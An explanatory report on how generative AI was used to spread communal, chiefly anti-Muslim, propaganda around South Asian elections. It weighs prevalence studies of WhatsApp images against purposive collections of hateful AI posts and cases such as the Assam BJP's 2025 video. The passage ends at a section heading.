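# Generative AI and communal religious tension in South Asian elections

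## What is communal politics, and what can generative AI add to it?

In South Asia, communal politics means political competition between religious communities and the hostility that often goes with it. It existed before India, Pakistan and Bangladesh became independent states. Generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, audio or video from a prompt, improved sharply just before all three countries held national elections in 2024. Since then, parties, their supporters and anonymous accounts have used it to fabricate statements by politicians, depict voters who don't exist and portray one community as a danger to another. People disagree about how widespread this was and whether it changed anything.

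In Indian usage, communalism refers to "suspicion, fear and hostility between members of different religious communities", according to the historian Gyanendra Pandey, as reported by the Institute of Lifelong Learning, University of Delhi. Elsewhere, "communal" describes things that people share, such as a kitchen. Tejani (2014), in *What is ‘communal’?*, dates the Indian sense to the 1920s and 1930s, when Indian nationalists took over a colonial word and changed its meaning. Historians disagree about how old the hostility is. Gupta and Legg (2023), in *Communal Geographies*, contrast C.A. Bayly, who traced communal conflict back to eighteenth-century wars over land and religious buildings, with Romila Thapar, who held that people before British rule identified with a sect more than with any overall Hindu or Muslim community. Many of the scholars they survey partly blame British policy, including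 a census that counted and compared religious communities. In 1947 Partition split British India into India and Muslim-majority Pakistan amid mass violence, and Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan in 1971.

Tejani objects that the word "communal" covers both bigotry and ordinary interest-group politics. During the 2014 campaign, the candidate Shazia Ilmi caused outrage by urging Muslims to vote in their own interest. Around the same time, another speaker urged a crowd to evict Muslims and occupy their homes. People called both "communal". The Model Code of Conduct, the Election Commission of India's rules for parties and candidates during a campaign, doesn't separate the two either, since it forbids appeals to "communal feelings" for votes. This distinction is also necessary with AI, because a festival greeting in a candidate's synthetic voice courts a religious community without attacking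 anyone.

### Communities and accusations

Hindus are the majority in India but a minority in Bangladesh, where most people are Muslim. India's population was 79.8% Hindu and 14.2% Muslim (172 million people) at the 2011 census, according to Pew Research Center's *Key findings about the religious composition of India*. Bangladesh's was about 91% Sunni Muslim and 8% Hindu at the 2022 census, according to the US State Department's *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom*. Hadid (2026) reports in *Hindu minority in Bangladesh faces surge in attacks after 2024 uprising* that Hindus there have faced a surge of vigilante attacks since protesters ousted Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024.

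Pakistan's 2023 census classed 96.4% of the population as Muslim, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Its religious minorities are therefore either small or themselves Muslim. Shia Muslims are 10 to 15% of the country's Muslims. The EUAA puts Hindus at about 4 million, most of them in Sindh province, and Christians at about 3 million. Ahmadis regard themselves as Muslims, but a 1974 constitutional amendment declared them non-Muslim, and the census lists them separately. It counted around 165,000, but many Ahmadis hide their faith, so other estimates reach 600,000.

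Three accusations recur in the material that circulates about these groups.

India's governing Hindu nationalist party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), uses the word "infiltrator" for people who have entered the country illegally, chiefly from Bangladesh. Its leaders accuse them of altering the population, distorting the electoral rolls and straining welfare (Krishnan, 2026, *India*). Pew Research Center judges claims of many millions of undocumented Muslim migrants implausible. Human rights groups told Krishnan that earlier drives against migrants had swept up Indian citizens, particularly Bengali-speaking Muslims.

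"Love jihad" is the claim that Muslim men lure Hindu women into marriage in order to convert them. According to the Bridge Initiative (2024), a Georgetown University project, India's National Investigation Agency looked for such a conspiracy and in 2018 found none. Senior BJP leaders still campaign on the claim, and 11 of India's 28 states had passed anti-conversion laws by January 2023.

Blasphemy carries the death penalty in Pakistan. The state has never executed anyone for it, but in the past decade vigilantes have killed dozens of people after accusations. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that accusers often wanted to gain land or money or to ruin a rival, and that most victims came from marginalised groups.

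### The elections

| Election | Voting | Main parties |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, national | 7 January 2024 | Awami League (governing, under Sheikh Hasina); the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) boycotted |
| Pakistan, national | 8 February 2024 | Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, whose candidates ran as independents; Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz (PML-N); Pakistan Peoples Party (PPP) |
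| India, national | 19 April to 1 June 2024 | BJP (governing, under Narendra Modi) and allies; Indian National Congress and allies |
| Bangladesh, national | 12 February 2026 | BNP; Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party; the Awami League could not stand |
| Assam, Indian state | April 2026 | BJP (governing); Congress |
| West Bengal, Indian state | April 2026 | Trinamool Congress (governing); BJP |

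Assam and West Bengal both border Bangladesh, and "infiltrators" were a main theme in each campaign. Amit Shah, India's home minister, told an Assam rally that Congress had sheltered them, according to *HM Amit Shah promises to send all infiltrators back* (2026), a report by the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR. Warsi reported for the American programme PBS NewsHour that Prime Minister Modi asked the crowd at his Assam rallies whether "these infiltrators" should not be expelled. Assam's government has said that it acts only against illegal immigrants. The BJP won West Bengal by a landslide, and within weeks the state had sent about 4,800 people across the border, by the new chief minister's count. For a Bengali-speaking Muslim, an image of "infiltrators" is therefore propaganda about a policy that the authorities are carrying out.

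### What campaigns did without AI

Human Rights Watch's *India* has the best count of communal speech in the 2024 Indian campaign. It covers all 173 speeches that Prime Minister Modi gave after the Model Code took effect on 16 March. Human Rights Watch found Islamophobic remarks in at least 110 of them, or 64%. On 14 May in Jharkhand, for example, Modi told a crowd that infiltrators "have threatened the security of our sisters and daughters", which combines the accusation about migration with the fear behind "love jihad". Modi denies being biased against Muslims. "We are not against Muslims. That is not our domain," he said of the BJP and its affiliates, and he told journalists that a politician who started talking in terms of Hindu and Muslim would be unfit for public life.

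The dispute is partly about who the infiltrators are. Human Rights Watch takes the word to mean Muslims, and adds that gloss in brackets when it quotes Modi. The BJP says it means illegal migrants. At Katwa in West Bengal in April 2026, according to News On AIR (2026), Modi promised full constitutional rights for refugees and expulsion for infiltrators, and said that a BJP state government would speed up grants of citizenship under the Citizenship Amendment Act. But as Gupta and Legg point out, that act offers citizenship to undocumented migrants from Pakistan and Bangladesh only if they are not Muslim. The distinction between refugee and infiltrator is therefore largely religious, which makes Human Rights Watch's reading of the word more convincing than the BJP's. Its count also doesn't depend on that word alone, because Modi also falsely said that Congress meant to give Muslims priority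 in sport and would choose the national cricket team by religion. The count still depends on the organisation's own judgement of what is Islamophobic, and a stricter definition would produce a lower total.

The BJP also made similar claims in images on its social media accounts. On 30 April 2024 its official Instagram account posted an animated video telling non-Muslims that Congress would seize their wealth and give it to Muslims. The video reportedly drew 1.6 million views before it was removed. Political campaigns used animation long before image generators existed.

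False images were already common before generative AI. Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, joined more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics and collected 1.6 million images between October 2018 and June 2019, a period that included the 2019 national election. Three journalists labelled the 2,000 most widely shared images and another 500 chosen at random. About 26% of the popular images were false, against 13% of the random ones, so Garimella and Eckles weighted the results to correct for the extra popular images. They estimated that about 13% of all images shared in the groups were known misinformation: roughly 10% that the journalists recognised as false and 3% that fact-checkers had already debunked.

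That 13% covers falsehoods on every subject, religious or not. It probably understates the problem within those groups, because the journalists could not verify or debunk about 42% of the images. The figure may not hold for WhatsApp as a whole, because the researchers could join only groups with publicly advertised links, which excluded private family and neighbourhood chats. About a quarter of the groups they could join belonged to the BJP or to religious groups loosely supporting it, compared with 5% for Congress.

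About 34% of the false images were cheapfakes, which were old photographs given a false story, such as earlier pictures presented as showing the result of an Indian attack on Pakistan. Another 30% were memes with invented quotations or statistics. Only about 10% were doctored photographs, the category that a modern image model most obviously makes easier to produce. In 2019, anyone who wanted to mislead a WhatsApp group could usually do so by finding an existing picture online and adding a false caption.

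### Kinds of synthetic media, and what each is for

A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, mislabelling or reusing real footage. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, such as a speech with an inflammatory sentence added. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, and it may be made with that person's consent. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Indian campaign teams commissioned religious greetings in their candidates' voices in 2024. A synthetic persona is an invented, AI-generated person presented as a real voter, official or witness, such as a rickshaw driver explaining on camera how he will vote. An AI illustration depicts a claim or a fear without passing as a recording of a real event, such as a glossy picture of a faceless crowd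 pouring over a border fence.

Some writers call all of these deepfakes, while Daepp and colleagues use the word only for hidden and hostile portrayals. An AI label is a notice on a post that its content was made or altered with AI. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-made. A person can do this even when no fake has been made, as long as the public knows that fakes exist.

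These forms serve different purposes. Deepfakes and hostile voice clones deceive people about a fact, and they should lose much of their force if the public learns that the recording is false. Other forms invent supporters. A synthetic voter may say nothing false about any candidate, but it falsely suggests that somebody holds the opinion it expresses. Text can also invent supporters. Daepp and colleagues describe "AIPasta", the use of a language model to reword one message many times so that it looks like many people's posts. An Indian influencer told them that the variety mattered because fact-checkers notice when accounts repeat the same caption.

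A picture that illustrates a fear is harder to rebut, because it makes no claim that a fact-checker could test. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, told researchers about making one candidate's image deliberately "cartoony" so that nobody would take it for a photograph. Shrivastav thought it worked anyway, because "the people who understand that narrative do not care whether the image is real". That image flattered a politician, but the same reasoning applies to one that vilifies a community. Viewers already know that such a picture is artificial, so labelling it as AI-generated gives them no new information.

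Different accusations suit different kinds of AI-generated media. "Infiltrator" and "love jihad" are claims about whole populations, which no single recording could prove, so they lend themselves to illustration. A blasphemy charge accuses a particular person of a particular act, so a convincing fake could get that person killed. But an accuser may not need a convincing fake. Human Rights Watch interviewed a Christian beautician in Lahore whose salon a mob wrecked after a claim that a boy had found pages of the Quran in the rubbish.

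Daepp and colleagues conclude that Indian creators used AI mainly to persuade, and often made its use obvious to limit their legal and reputational risk. They interviewed 37 people in India in June 2024, including consultants, influencers, fact-checkers and journalists. Creators who agree to an interview tend to have reputations and businesses to protect, and people are reluctant to admit to fraud, so the finding is weaker for anonymous accounts, which the researchers say face fewer constraints. They found that AI mostly added efficiency. Cheapfakes could often look as real as anything AI produced, but AI let a small team turn a text message into a video, vary it to escape detection and work in languages its members did not speak. The tools remained weaker in languages with little digital text or speech to train on. The Indian fact-checkers and journalists also named violence between communities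 among the harms they feared, though the interviews do not show how often it happened.

### Three kinds of evidence

Human Rights Watch found Islamophobic remarks in 64% of Modi's campaign speeches. India Hate Lab, a Washington group that documents hate speech, found conspiracy theories, chiefly "love jihad", in 63% of the events it recorded in 2023, according to the Bridge Initiative. The similar percentages can easily mislead because they are shares of different things. The first covers one politician's speeches in one campaign, while the second covers only events that the group had already classed as hate speech, so it doesn't measure how common such events are among India's political rallies.

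India Hate Lab's collection works like a purposive sample, in which researchers choose accounts, posts or events because they expect to find what they are studying there. If a team gathers a thousand AI images from two hundred accounts known for anti-Muslim posts, it can describe the images' themes and style, count their likes and perhaps identify their makers. But the team cannot tell how many Indians saw such an image, or what fraction of political content the images made up, because it did not look at ordinary accounts.

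To measure how common such content is, researchers need a prevalence study, which samples the messages people receive and estimates what share contain it. Garimella and Eckles ran one for false images in public groups in 2019, and researchers studied the prevalence of AI images on WhatsApp in 2024. This method works poorly for rare content. If one message in a thousand is a communal deepfake, a sample of 500 will probably contain none, and a single clip that sets off a riot in one town would barely affect a national average.

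In a test of a platform, researchers submit their own posts or advertisements that break a company's rules and record how many it accepts, or they send hateful requests to an AI model and count the refusals. If a platform approves most of the test advertisements, its screening is poor, and a campaign that wanted to run such advertisements could probably have done so. Finding out whether any campaign did requires the other two methods.

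## How much AI-generated material circulated in India's 2024 general election, and how much attacked a religious community?

Generative AI produced about 1% of the images in a large sample of WhatsApp groups in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, during the 2024 election. About 1% of those AI images were hate speech. Both estimates come from Chauchard and Garimella's *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (2026), the first large prevalence study of AI images in an Indian election. They cover only one state and exclude video and audio, but they are far lower than most people expected.

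Before the 2024 elections, commentators around the world predicted a "deepfake deluge". The Indian fact-checkers and journalists whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed had also expected people to use AI mainly to deceive voters about candidates and events. Technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that everybody had foreseen a "scorched earth future", but that campaigns ended up using deepfakes to contact voters and make political memes.

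### How the researchers counted

WhatsApp encrypts messages, so nobody outside a conversation can sample what people receive. Chauchard and Garimella therefore asked people to donate their data. They recruited 3,547 participants across nine districts and used software that removed names and blurred faces on the participant's own phone. They collected roughly 6,500 groups, 5.5 million messages and 2.1 million images from March to July 2024, which covers the whole voting period.

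Donated data includes private groups, which Garimella and Eckles could not reach in 2019. Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, analysed donations from the same state and election. They report somewhat different numbers of participants and groups but the same 5.5 million messages, so the two papers probably use the same dataset. About 10% of the groups were explicitly political. The rest included family, work, religious, news and village council groups, where people come across politics without looking for it.

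Because 2.1 million images were too many to inspect by eye, Chauchard and Garimella drew a random 10%, or about 210,000. Gemma 3, a freely downloadable Google model, flagged any that looked AI-generated, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked the flagged images. Experts reviewed the 3,158 that remained and confirmed roughly half of them, about 1,500, as AI-generated, which is 0.7% of the sample.

The weak point of this method is the first filter, because no person reviews the AI images that it misclassifies as photographs. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the filter's recall, the share of AI images it catches, by testing it on images of known origin and rechecking some of the WhatsApp images it had discarded. They estimated recall at 64%, so dividing the observed 0.7% by 0.64 gives a corrected estimate of about 1.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 1.8%.

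The filter's recall depended heavily on which model had made the image. It caught 98% of test images from Stable Diffusion XL but only 49% of those from FLUX.1, which is more photorealistic. The filter relied only on an image's appearance, so it did worst on the most realistic images. FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, after the collection had ended, so it could not have produced any of these WhatsApp images. Even if every AI image in the groups had been as hard to catch as one from FLUX.1, the true share would be about 1.4%.

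The correction covers only the first filter. GPT-4o and the experts may also have rejected some AI-generated images, so 1.1% is best treated as a lower bound. But the forecasts could be right only if the error were very large. For AI to have made 10% of the images, the whole process would have had to miss 93% of the AI-generated ones.

### What the AI images showed

Of the AI images, 67% were what Chauchard and Garimella call "phatic", meaning that people send them to keep in touch rather than to convey information. These included good-morning greetings, festival wishes and pictures of gods. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political and 3.1% partisan. Of the 46 partisan images, about 39 (84%) favoured the BJP.

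AI-generated images made up 1.1% of the images, and around 1% of those were hate speech, so roughly one image in every 9,000 was both AI-generated and hateful. If that rate held for all 2.1 million images in the collection, it would contain about 230 hateful AI images, or one for every 28 groups over five months.

This figure is much less certain than the 1.1%. It rests on about 15 hateful images in the sample, and chance alone could plausibly have produced anything from 8 to 25, or between one image in 17,000 and one in 5,000. It also assumes that the AI images the filter missed were hateful as often as those it caught. That is reasonable for AI illustrations, whose glossy style is easy to spot, but riskier for realistic fake photographs of, say, a burning temple, which the filter was most likely to miss.

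The hateful images repeated old accusations such as "love jihad". Misinformation was also rare and was mostly false health advice and pictures of impossibly grand infrastructure.

What counts as hateful is also a matter of judgement. Nemani and Garimella had 40 local people label WhatsApp messages, with at least three judging each message. Agreement between the annotators on most categories was only 0.3 to 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They sometimes considered messages routine that the researchers thought were clearly hateful. The 1% figure comes from a separate labelling exercise, but the same difficulty applies, and because the figure is so small, a broader definition could easily double it.

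Devotional pictures are the hardest to classify. Religious groups and groups supporting the BJP or Hindutva (Hindu nationalism) accounted for about twice the share of AI images that their numbers would predict. Chauchard and Garimella treat this material as overwhelmingly benign. *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an earlier paper by Garimella, put AI pictures of muscular gods and Hindu men under the heading "Projecting Hindu supremacy", but added that such pictures are not inherently sinister. A Muslim neighbour can feel threatened by a warrior god on a festival greeting that the sender meant as devotion. For counting attacks on a community, the later classification is better, because a picture of a god contains no accusation. Measuring how far AI contributed to Hindu nationalist feeling would require counting many more images than the 15 or so that were openly hateful.

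AI images were also less likely than others to go viral, defined here as carrying WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. WhatsApp adds this label once a message is at least five forwards away from its original sender. Chauchard and Garimella suggest that the synthetic look puts people off, but the images' subject matter can explain at least part of the gap. In Nemani and Garimella's data, 0.67% of greeting images went viral, compared with 1.43% of political images and 5.67% of images about violence. Most AI images were greetings or similar images, so they would have spread less even if they hadn't looked synthetic. The result therefore gives little reason to think that a hateful AI picture would spread less than a hateful photograph.

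### Video, sound and the rest of India

The study covers only still images, so its most important gap is video, the format that spreads most. About 65% of the political content that Nemani and Garimella examined was images or video rather than text. About 10% of political videos went viral, roughly seven times the rate for political images, and 24% of videos about violence did.

People working on deepfakes in India told the World Economic Forum (2024) that during the election they saw fewer deepfakes but more videos with synthetic audio. Many were cheapfakes apart from the AI voice laid over ordinary footage. Nobody has measured how common these videos were, and the 1.1% estimate covers only images.

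It is hard to say whether Uttar Pradesh had more or less AI material than other states. Its main language is Hindi, and according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024), Indian deepfakes in 2024 were mostly in English and Hindi because the tools handled regional languages badly. That suggests there was less synthetic speech in states where other languages dominate, though images without words can spread easily between language regions.

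Donation also introduces bias. Nemani and Garimella warn that volunteers may be more digitally literate or more willing to share than other users. Members of groups devoted to abusing Muslims have an obvious reason to refuse to donate, which would make the estimate of hateful material too low. The estimate is also limited to WhatsApp, while the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) covers anti-Muslim AI pictures across social media.

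### Other counts

Three other counts also found little AI material, although they measured different things.

Garimella's earlier paper covers August to October 2023, several months before the election. About 400 people in three villages donated data. Garimella examined by hand about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times, and found that fewer than a dozen were made using AI.

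Chauchard and Garimella then published an estimate in *Nature* in 2024. Gupta and Mathews (2024), in *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*, report that it covered 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh and 1,858 viral messages, of which 1% contained AI-generated content. These numbers are very close to those in the earlier paper, so the two probably share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Gupta and Mathews present the 1% as a finding about the election, but the messages may well date from the autumn before it.

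The fact-checkers' figure comes from Project Shakti, a collaboration funded by the Google News Initiative in which more than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms shared and translated fact-checks. Syed Nazakat, who coordinated it, told the journalism institute Poynter that 2% of the content they checked was AI-generated, "far less than we expected". The project produced over 6,600 fact-checks in three months, so 2% would be about 130 items.

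| Source | Period | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella | August to October 2023 | About 2,000 viral WhatsApp items | Under 1% |
| *Nature* article, as reported by Gupta and Mathews | Probably overlaps with the above | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | 1% |
| Chauchard and Garimella | March to July 2024 | About 210,000 WhatsApp images, viral or not | 1.1% after correction |
| Project Shakti, as reported by Nyariki | April to June 2024 | Claims that fact-checkers chose to examine | 2% |

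The 1.1% and 2% figures are close only by coincidence. Shakti's figure is a share of suspicious claims, most of which reached fact-checkers because somebody doubted them, while the WhatsApp figure is a share of all images, including wedding photographs and shop advertisements. Shakti's total also leaves out hateful pictures that make no checkable claim. Still, the fact-checkers were looking for the deceptive AI fakes that people had feared, in many languages and far beyond Uttar Pradesh, so their low figure covers some of what the WhatsApp study leaves out.

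### Cases that involved religion

The best-known fakes and cartoons about religion in this campaign either did not use AI or cannot be shown to have used it.

In April 2024 the Jharkhand branch of Congress shared a video in which Amit Shah, the home minister, seemed to promise to abolish quotas for the Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. India reserves places in education and public employment for these official categories of historically disadvantaged groups. BOOM (2024), an Indian fact-checking outlet, traced the footage to a speech Shah gave in Telangana in April 2023. In that speech, he promised to end a quota for Muslims, which he called unconstitutional, and give it to the other groups. Somebody had cut the reference to Muslims and inserted Shah's later words about the castes and tribes.

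That is splicing, and BOOM mentions no AI. The BJP nevertheless accused Congress of using deepfake technology and complained to the Election Commission. The OECD's *Congress Accused of Using Deepfake for Political Propaganda* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the accusation, so a count of Indian deepfakes from that database will include a cheapfake. The forgery was also less communal than the real speech, which attacked a benefit for Muslims, because the editor removed the references to Muslims.

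In one clip, Mallikarjun Kharge, the president of Congress, seemed to say that the party would distribute Hindus' wealth to Muslims, an accusation the BJP was making at the time. According to Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024), the footage was real but mislabelled. X had shown it 43,000 times without any warning, although fact-checkers had already debunked it.

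On 4 May 2024 the BJP's Karnataka branch posted a cartoon about quotas. In it, caricatures of the Congress leaders Rahul Gandhi and Siddaramaiah place a large egg labelled "Muslim" in a nest beside three smaller eggs, which stand for the castes and tribes. After the eggs hatch, Gandhi gives all the "funds" to the biggest chick, which wears a skullcap, according to The Wire. Onmanorama (2024) reported that the post had 1.5 million views on X in under five hours. On 7 May, half an hour before voting ended in Karnataka, the Election Commission asked X to remove it.

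News reports call this video "animated", and none says that AI made it. The same is true of two other videos. A BJP member of parliament from Telangana shared one on 6 May, with the same two caricatures and a boat in place of the nest. Alt News, another fact-checking outlet, thought the style pointed to a single creator. The BJP posted the other on Instagram on 30 April. Sobhan (2024) reports in *Is India's election watchdog toothless against Modi?* that it called Muslims "invaders, terrorists, robbers, and thieves". A studio could have drawn all three with ordinary animation software, so without evidence from the makers, they should not be counted as AI propaganda, although they were part of the communal propaganda of 2024.

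The clearest examples of communal material that definitely used AI are in Garimella's collection from 2023. In one viral video, a synthetic persona of a muscular Hindu monk makes hateful remarks about Muslims and recalls the injustices of past Muslim rulers. Its maker needed a picture, a sound file and a lip-syncing tool. In another video of the same type, a woman complains that Muslims get preferential treatment. These videos are not deepfakes because they don't show real people.

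Other AI images in the collection were about religion but attacked no one. Several were presented as pictures of the new railway station at Ayodhya, where builders were finishing a temple to the god Ram at the time. Hindu nationalists had demolished a mosque in Ayodhya in 1992.

The AI fakes that drew the most attention in 2024 were about political parties. Gupta and Mathews describe videos in which the film stars Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan appeared to criticise Modi and endorse Congress, and a clone of Rahul Gandhi's voice taking the oath as prime minister before voting had finished. They also list anti-Muslim advertisements that Meta approved, but these were submitted only to test the company's screening.

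AI can also spread communal speech that a politician really made. Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024) states that AI tools conveyed some of the Modi campaign's violent rhetoric about Muslims, and blames the rhetoric for the harm more than the tools. This is reasonable, since crowds heard much of it from Modi in person, but translation could matter a great deal in a country with so many languages. Modi used Bhashini, an AI translation tool, to address people outside the Hindi-speaking states. Fact-checkers would have no reason to record a faithful AI translation of a hostile speech, because it is neither false nor fake, and a study of images would not include it.

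### Text written by AI

Nobody knows how much of the campaign's text came from language models. Garimella found no AI-written messages in the 2023 collection and suggested that either Hindi text generation was still at an early stage or people cannot recognise AI-written text. The second explanation deserves to be taken seriously, because a short political comment gives a reader almost nothing to check, whereas a picture may have visible flaws such as six fingers or waxy skin. Campaigners may also be hiding their use of AI, like the influencer whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed.

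In May 2024 OpenAI reported that STOIC, a political campaign firm in Israel, had used OpenAI's models to write comments for fake accounts. The comments aimed at India were in English, criticised the BJP and praised Congress. OpenAI described them as partisan and did not report that they attacked a religious community. It said that it had disrupted the activity aimed at India less than 24 hours after it began. OpenAI found the operation by investigating its own users, a check that a firm running an openly available model on its own computers would not have faced.

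### Why the flood did not come

Researchers disagree about why there was so little deceptive AI material, and their explanations lead to different expectations about later elections.

The Forum on Information and Democracy emphasises the cost and technical limits of the tools in explaining why there were few deepfakes. Sophisticated ones were expensive, and a convincing regional accent was harder to produce than people had assumed. The Forum expected more deepfakes as costs fell.

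Chauchard and Garimella agree that the technology was awkward to use but add that cheapfakes were cheaper and more persuasive. Pratik Sinha of Alt News made the same argument to Context during the campaign, saying that viewers recognise an AI-generated video of a dead politician as propaganda but tend to believe a real clip with a false label. The Kharge video fits this well. If Sinha is right, better image models will not change much until their output is more believable than real footage, which is free.

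Daepp and colleagues give more weight to law and reputation. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI media company, stopped making deepfakes for a time after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal and Modi spoke out against the technology. Jadoun later signed a transparency pledge with other creators and began adding a visible watermark. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a marketing firm, said that clients would stop hiring anyone they caught doing something shady.

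Gupta and Mathews report that one AI expert turned down many requests from politicians for worse material. Some wanted fake audio of an opponent's blunder, or an opponent's face on sexual images. Others wanted fake videos of their own candidate so that they could later dismiss real damaging footage as fake too, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". These requests suggest that the tools were already good enough for politicians to want them, which counts against technical limits as the full explanation.

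The warnings may also have helped prevent the predicted deepfakes. Daepp and colleagues credit fact-checkers' preparations with reducing hostile deepfakes. According to the World Economic Forum, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs banned several users after Indian fact-checkers reported them. Sinha, however, told Context that social media companies had spent money on debunking deepfakes that hardly existed. Either successful prevention or an exaggerated danger could explain the low numbers.

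Anonymous accounts face little restraint from law or reputation, and they benefit from falling costs as much as anyone. By 2025 Alt News treated AI as a major source of disinformation, and it fact-checked 39 AI-generated images and videos that year.

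## How did AI imagery about Muslims spread in India after the 2024 vote?

AI-generated attacks on Muslims multiplied on Hindu nationalist social media accounts from June 2024, as India's general election ended. By September 2025, the BJP's official Assam account was posting AI-generated videos, and at least two drew more than a million views before the April 2026 state elections.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate found 1,326 hateful AI images and videos about Muslims, dating from May 2023 to May 2025, on 297 public accounts in Hindi and English. Very few are from before June 2024. Chauchard and Garimella stopped collecting WhatsApp images in July 2024, so their finding that hateful AI images were extremely rare covers only the first weeks of this increase.

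### Accounts chosen for their hostility

The 297 accounts in the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *New Report* (2025) are a purposive sample. The researchers started with Hindu nationalist accounts that had large followings and a documented history of targeting religious minorities. They then manually reviewed the accounts' posts and kept only those that used AI visuals and made explicitly hateful references to Muslims, so the collection can't show how common such posts were.

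The Center called its collection "only a microcosm" of what was happening across platforms, according to Nikkei Asia's *AI tools amplify anti-Muslim hate on Indian social media*. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from a sample of accounts already known for posting hate. The 1,326 posts average only four or five per account over 25 months. Because the researchers chose accounts that posted actively, AI-generated hate was probably a small part of what even these accounts published.

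The collection is more useful for showing what the images were like. Most fell under four themes:

- **Conspiracy theories.** These include "love jihad", "population jihad" (the claim that Muslims have children in order to outnumber Hindus) and "rail jihad" (the claim that Muslims sabotage trains).
- **Exclusion and dehumanisation.** Some images showed Muslims as snakes wearing skullcaps.
- **Sexualised pictures of Muslim women.**
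- **Violence made attractive.** Cartoon styles made attacks on Muslims look harmless or funny.

Scroll's *AI-generated images fuelling hate against Muslims in India, says US thinktank report* describes two AI illustrations. In one, a muscular man in a saffron dhoti, the colour of Hindu nationalism, carries a young woman in a headscarf through the rain. The artist reverses the religions in the "love jihad" story and presents it here as romance. In the other, a man in a skullcap holds a knife under a sign for "Abdul beef shop" while cows weep outside.

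The Center attributes the rise to better and more widely available image generators, and suggests that OpenAI's addition of DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in September 2023 helped. The dates don't fit this very well, because if access had been the main obstacle, these accounts should have used the tools heavily over the next nine months, which included a national election. The two peaks in the data have clearer causes. The "rail jihad" theory was circulating in September 2024, and AI imitations of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli were fashionable in March 2025. Part of the growth may also not be real, because users and platforms had had more time to delete the older posts before the researchers collected them.

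### How much engagement the posts drew

The Center gives two totals for Instagram. The first, 1.8 million, counts likes, comments and shares on 462 posts. The second, 2.32 million, apparently adds about 450,000 views.

The same problem affects the total for the whole collection. The Center reports 27.3 million "engagements", but about 24.5 million of these are views, 24.1 million of them from X. The total therefore counts scrolling past a picture on X the same as sharing one on Instagram. Likes, comments and shares are a better basis for comparing platforms, and they averaged about 4,000 per post on Instagram, 1,500 on X and 400 on Facebook. These averages support the Center's conclusion that Instagram was the most effective amplifier, but only for active responses, because the Center could barely measure views there.

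Its best-known finding is less secure. It reports that sexualised images of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions. But all the likes, comments and shares in the collection total only 2.8 million, so most of the 6.7 million must be views. Almost all the views come from X, so a theme could rank first simply because more of its posts appeared there.

The Center also found that Hindu nationalist news outlets, notably OpIndia, Sudarshan News and Panchjanya, made and spread some of the images. The material could spread without a political party putting its name to it, but in Assam a party later did so.

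### "Assam without BJP"

On 15 September 2025 the Assam BJP posted a 31-second AI-generated video on X, set in a future where the party has lost power. In it, men in skullcaps and women in burqas fill Guwahati airport, the zoo, the stadium and the tea estates. Muslim "infiltrators" enter the state and take government land, and men chop beef by the roadside. The video ends with a prediction that Assam will become 90% Muslim and the advice "Choose your vote carefully".

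Its political target was Gaurav Gogoi, the leader of Congress in Assam and the BJP's main opponent there. According to ThePrint's *Beef, borders & bigotry*, it shows Gogoi and Rahul Gandhi in front of a Pakistani flag. The caption called the scene the dream of "Paaijaan", the Assam BJP's nickname for Gogoi. The nickname blends "Pakistan" with *bhaijaan*, a word for "brother" associated with Muslims.

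The video had nearly 5 million views and 19,000 likes when Alt News reported on it in an article that The Wire republished as *Assam BJP’s X Handle*. Its view count was about a fifth of the total that all 509 X posts in the Center's collection received over two years. The post had disappeared by 9 October, two days after the Supreme Court issued a notice about it to the party and X.

Alt News also sorted 100 of the account's posts from 1 to 12 September, before this video appeared, and judged nearly 40% of them communal. In one AI video, a Muslim man urges people to vote for Gogoi so that Muslims can have land for a "Miyaland". "Miya" is a derogatory term in Assam for Muslims of Bengali origin. The speaker is an unusual synthetic persona because his endorsement is meant to put viewers off the candidate.

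Pijush Hazarika, a BJP leader in Assam, defended the September video as a warning about illegal immigration. He argued that critics who called it Islamophobic were suggesting that all Muslims are illegal immigrants. But the video itself makes that connection. It closes with a percentage of Muslims, not immigrants, and identifies infiltrators only by religious dress, which Muslim citizens also wear. Muslims already made up about 34% of Assam's population at the 2011 census, and they include Assamese-speaking and Hindi-speaking communities as well as people of Bengali origin.

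Rahul Verma, a fellow at the Centre for Policy Research in Delhi, told ThePrint that people in Assam have long mobilised politically over migration from Bangladesh and that the current BJP government had "added a religious dimension". The AI video continued this old campaign in a new form, so its makers could rely on viewers to understand the story within half a minute.

### The shooting video

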